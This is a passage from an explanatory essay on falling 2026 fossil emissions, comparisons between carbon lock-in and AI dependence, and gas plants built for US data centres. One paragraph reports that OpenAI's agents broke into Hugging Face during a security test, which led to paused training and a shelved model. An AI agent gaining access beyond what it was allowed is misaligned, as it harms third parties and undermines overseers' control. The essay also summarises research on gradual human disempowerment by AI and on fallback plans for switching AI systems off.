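Oil produces roughly 12 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, gas 8 billion and coal 16 billion. If the earlier forecasts had been right, emissions would have risen by about 0.2 billion tonnes, close to the 0.25 billion that the companion study implies. The agreement is encouraging, but the war does not explain all of the change in the forecasts. Evans points out that a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, increased the need for cooling and reduced hydropower in some countries, which raised coal use. China also wasted more of its wind and solar power.

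The war did not cause a large return to coal. Few countries can switch much of their electricity from gas to coal. Climate TRACE (2026), a group that tracks emissions from individual sites, found that power-sector emissions fell by 0.3% in the first half of the year and that emissions from mainly coal-fired plants fell by 0.7%.

### Where the war caused substitution

The effects of the war and of clean technology are harder to separate in practice than in a calculation, because expensive oil gives people a reason to use alternatives they already have. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates that China used 9% less oil from April to June than a year earlier, and 16% less in transport. Electric vehicles and public transport were important reasons. China's total emissions fell by 1% even though coal power increased, and this was the first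 fall caused by lower oil use.

A driver who leaves the petrol car at home and takes the train may go back to driving it when petrol gets cheaper, but one who replaces it with an electric car probably won't go back to petrol. The war's lasting effect on emissions therefore depends on how many people bought new equipment, which annual emissions figures don't measure.

Governments that fixed fuel prices weakened both responses. CSIRO reports that the closure of the strait did not reduce emissions from road transport in India or Japan, because both governments controlled pump prices. India's total emissions are on course to rise by 4.4%, partly as a rebound from slow growth in 2025. Emissions in China, the United States and the European Union are falling by 0.9% to 1.5%.

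### Whether emissions have peaked

According to CSIRO, fossil emissions fell by 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5% in the financial crisis and 5.7% in the pandemic, but rose to new highs after each shock. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the companion study, expects another rebound "when the oil tensions go away", Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports. In its July forecast, the IEA also expected oil demand to recover in 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* (2026).

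The researchers agree that 2026 does not establish a peak in emissions. Glen Peters, one of the project's researchers, says that a one-year drop counts as a peak only if structural change caused it, and that clean technology is not yet growing fast enough to secure one. Friedlingstein thinks emissions could rise again as early as 2027. Le Quéré is more hopeful about the years after that, and believes even faster growth in clean technology could reverse the rise in global emissions within a few years.

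China produces 32% of fossil emissions. Friedlingstein hopes that its emissions have peaked but says it would take about five years of data to be sure. Philippe Ciais, a climate scientist in France, warns that more foreign orders for Chinese goods could raise the country's emissions again.

The companion study projects that even with faster deployment, clean technology would offset only 64–79% of the growth in emissions from rising energy demand by 2028. At 79%, emissions would stop rising if that growth were about a fifth smaller. This gives some support to limiting demand as well as building clean power, as researchers argue in the University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains*. They recommend more efficient equipment and cities where people need cars less. Both would also reduce how much clean power the world has to build.

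## What the carbon case suggests about dependence on AI

Data centres add to the energy demand that clean power has to meet. Some researchers also worry that people could become dependent on AI itself, much as they did on fossil fuels.

### Three accounts of AI lock-in

Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, apply the idea of carbon lock-in to AI. They argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, using criteria from the infrastructure scholar Susan Leigh Star. Infrastructure is embedded in other systems, and people notice it mainly when it fails. Each new layer also has to fit the one beneath, as the early internet had to run over telephone lines. They say that a society that relies on AI in this way also commits itself to the chips, minerals, sensors, electricity and waste disposal that AI needs.

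These criteria show that AI resembles infrastructure, but they don't measure how hard AI would be to give up. One of the paper's examples is the 2021 Facebook outage, which left many businesses in Ghana unable to function. Those businesses presumably relied on Facebook's pages and messages more than its algorithms, so the outage is better evidence of dependence on one company's platform than of dependence on AI.

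In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" in a different sense, to mean reliance that leaves people less skilled, less able to manage alone, and exposed when AI systems fail or someone tampers with them. They believe this is already happening to individuals and whole countries, and that a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Much of their case rests on scenarios, which can show how harm might spread but not how likely it is.

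*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing that AI could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. If AI does the same work more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends any harm. Companies could then use their profits from AI to win favourable laws, which would raise those profits further. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

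Kulveit and colleagues mention oil only to compare a government funded by AI profits with a "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. They don't discuss why fossil fuels persist, so comparing AI with the individual mechanisms of carbon lock-in requires inference. There is also much less evidence about AI than about coal.

### Adoption and switching

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 22% of US firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. That is fast growth, but most firms did not report using AI, and the survey counts a firm as a user even if it could stop immediately.

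Rising adoption alone also does not show increasing returns, since firms may be buying a product that has improved. Scale economies are the most plausible of Arthur's four sources of increasing returns. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so each new customer lowers the average cost. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI system, whereas every human expert needs years of training. They also predict network effects, in which people who avoid AI would find it harder to take part in a culture that depends on it.

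Economies of scale favour large suppliers. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, argues that the pursuit of scale was a choice that left a handful of firms in control of the market. But customers can often switch suppliers, because most chatbots take instructions in ordinary language. A business can send the same request to another supplier's chatbot, although it would need to check the results again. No technical standard seems to tie users to one kind of AI as firmly as track gauge ties a railway to one kind of train.

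A driver who can choose between filling stations still needs petrol. Similarly, competition between AI companies lets users switch if one of them raises its prices or fails, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on AI as a whole.

### Chips and sunk cost

Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, while a coal station lasts about 45. If companies stopped buying AI chips now, most of the existing ones would probably be obsolete by the late 2030s, whereas a coal station that opened this year could still be running in 2070.

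AI systems also need repeated spending to stay useful. Robbins and van Wynsberghe note that many models failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because people's behaviour had changed, and developers had to build new ones. A paid-off coal station needs only fuel and upkeep. It seems to follow that AI would decline faster than coal if investors lost interest, and that governments have more frequent chances to influence what companies buy next.

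But because chips lose their value quickly, their owners also have a strong reason to keep them running and to open each data centre as early as possible. The buildings, power lines and power stations that support the chips last much longer.

### Who would defend AI

AI companies have a motive to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and governments have a motive to compete with one another. Utilities and coal owners had similar motives. Meng and Rode estimated how much lobbying reduced one climate bill's chances of passing, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no such estimate for AI.

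AI may also have less support from unions than coal had. Both unions and owners defended coal, but many workers have reason to fear AI. Its more likely allies are firms that have already cut staff and would find it expensive to rehire.

### Skills that decay with disuse

Substitutes for coal, such as solar panels, became cheaper as people bought more of them. For many tasks, the substitute for AI is a person who can do the work, and people lose skills they don't practise. If this comparison is right, the substitute for AI could get worse with time, unlike the substitutes for coal.

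Experiments give some support for this. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

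Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

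Reports of people relying too much on AI have also become more common, but according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they have made up a fairly steady share of all reported AI incidents over the past decade. This suggests that the number has grown mainly because more people use AI. A greater concern raised in the paper is that language models could weaken several connected skills at once, such as reasoning, writing and judgement, while still making mistakes in all of them. A calculator, by contrast, weakens only one skill and almost never gets a sum wrong.

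To judge how much the loss of doctors' skills matters, *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests asking how likely AI is to fail, how long a failure would last and how urgent the procedure is. As AI becomes more reliable, it should matter less that doctors lack their predecessors' skills, unless those skills are valuable for their own sake. According to the paper, today's doctors are likely to keep more of their skills than later generations who train with AI from the start.

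*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is much more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, skills decay far faster than they recover, and a society that delegates a task to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without it to regain the ability. That seems implausible while teachers and textbooks survive, since a medical school can train a new doctor in about a decade. The paper's suggested remedy of regular practice without AI, like a fire drill, is more useful and makes sense even if recovery takes only a few years.

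Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will stop learning skills before AI can do the work instead. Firms and students have less reason to invest in an ability that they expect AI to take over, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen later found, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Other changes in hiring may account for some of this gap, but firms that cut back on hiring beginners will eventually have fewer experts.

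Companies might keep too few skilled people because they have little reason to count their customers' losses, just as a coal station's owner has little reason to count climate damage without a carbon price. Suppose a company can keep a small trained team for $200,000 a year, and the team would cut the cost of a long AI failure from $3 million to $1 million. Keeping the team pays for the company only if the chance of such a failure is above 10% a year. If the team would also save customers $4 million, it is worth keeping for the company and its customers together at any chance above about 3%.

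### Measuring the harm

Scientists agree that CO2 warms the planet and can estimate how much warming each tonne causes. Although economists disagree about the cost of that warming, a government can still charge a price per tonne. Dependence on AI has no comparable unit to price, and people disagree about whether it is harmful at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly.

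Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, which might play the role that emissions accounts play in climate policy. But a rising share could mean either that people are losing influence or that they are getting better tools, and the paper lists how to tell these apart as an open research question.

### Pausing development and stopping use

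AI developers have shown that they can hold back new systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. The next month, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

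Neither decision required customers to give up a model they already relied on. An oil company can likewise cancel a new field without making anyone drive less. These pauses are evidence that developers can slow down, but they are little help in judging whether users could stop using the models they have.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but no workable way to operate without it. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and transitions tested in advance. Germany's coal reserve is a rough parallel, though for AI much of the reserve would have to be people, who would need to be paid and to keep practising their skills.

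### Gas plants for data centres

AI also strengthens carbon lock-in directly, by giving developers a reason to build new gas plants. Connecting a data centre to the American grid can take up to seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 report by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Developers are therefore planning "behind-the-meter" power stations, which supply a data centre without using the public grid. Net Power's abandoned carbon capture project in Texas became a plan for one of these power stations.

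They are willing to pay a lot for speed. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn as much as $10–12 billion per gigawatt. If that is a yearly figure, the cost of electricity hardly affects the decision. For a one-gigawatt site that runs all year, an extra $50 per megawatt-hour would come to:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 ≈ $0.44 billion a year

A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add about the same amount, $50 per megawatt-hour, if the plant emitted half a tonne per megawatt-hour. Even a high carbon price might therefore do less to stop these plants than a faster grid connection would.

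Conventional turbines can take five to seven years to arrive, so developers have turned to equipment they can get sooner. Cleanview found that this included generators on lorry trailers, turbines designed for aircraft and warships, and engines from a company that usually supplies cruise ships. Developers often mentioned renewables in their press releases, but about 75% of the equipment Cleanview could identify ran on gas, and almost no developers planned to build renewables in the short term.

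*Power Couple?* (2026) draws on Unruh and Arthur to model how lock-in can result from the interaction between companies' incentives to expand AI and governments' decisions about how much clean capacity to build. Companies may also contribute to lock-in by using AI to improve existing industries. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that this can prolong unsustainable ones. For example, AI could help an oil company extract oil more cheaply.

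### How many plants will open

The planned total has grown quickly. Cleanview counted 56 gigawatts at 46 American data centres in February 2026. The total had reached 97 gigawatts at about 60 data centres by August, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), and over 115 gigawatts by October, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF counts 165 gigawatts of gas power proposed alongside American data centres, but notes that this is not a forecast of what developers will build.

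Many of these plants may never open, because developers often pursue several sites and intend to build on only one. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, from June 2026, describes a large Texas project by Fermi America. Fermi said on its website that construction was under way, but satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. The company had no tenant, and without one it could not raise the money to build.

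Other projects have moved faster than Cleanview expected. In June about 2 gigawatts were operating, three-quarters of it at the data centres of Elon Musk's xAI near Memphis, and Cleanview forecast 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. By November 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, according to Newsroom America. Together these are about 18% of the planned 115 gigawatts. Companies other than xAI are also turning to on-site power. AFP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of it.

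### How much CO2 the plants could add

Data centres have had little effect on global emissions so far. The Global Carbon Project estimates that their growth added about 30 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, less than 0.1% of the world's fossil emissions.

The planned plants could add much more. AFP reports that the 97 gigawatts would emit more than 200 million tonnes a year even on very conservative assumptions. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, estimates 345 million tonnes a year if developers build every announced American plant. If that covers the 165 gigawatts, both estimates work out at about 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, so they differ mainly in how many plants they include.

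Not all of the 345 million tonnes would be additional, because the data centres would also cause emissions if they used grid power. Newsroom America reports that on-site gas would emit 152 million tonnes more than drawing the same power from the grid, a difference equal to about 10% of the American power sector's emissions in 2025. The difference is large partly because few of the plants will use combined-cycle turbines, which generate more electricity from the same amount of gas.

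At 2.1 million tonnes per gigawatt, the plants already operating or under construction would emit about 43 million tonnes a year. They would emit about 0.2 billion tonnes in total if they served as a bridge for five years, and about 1.3 billion if they ran for 30.

BloombergNEF warns that gas plants meant to be temporary may keep running after a grid connection arrives. Suppose fuel and upkeep cost a developer $45 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $70. The developer has already paid for the turbines, so it saves $25 per megawatt-hour by continuing to burn gas. If inefficient engines raise its running cost to $75, it has reason to switch. A trailer-mounted turbine is also easier to sell than a coal station, although the buyer may keep burning gas elsewhere. Vantage Data Centers in Virginia will be an early test. It has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025 and plans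 to connect to the grid eventually.

### Connecting data centres to the grid

BloombergNEF recommends connecting data centres to the grid faster while making the grid cleaner. One way to speed up connections is to discourage speculative applications by making developers commit money. After an Ohio utility did this, its queue of proposed projects shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Some places let data centres connect sooner if they bring new generation with them, but in many American regions that generation can be gas. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas, but they require developers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Most of these policies are too new for BloombergNEF to judge whether they shorten the wait or cut emissions.
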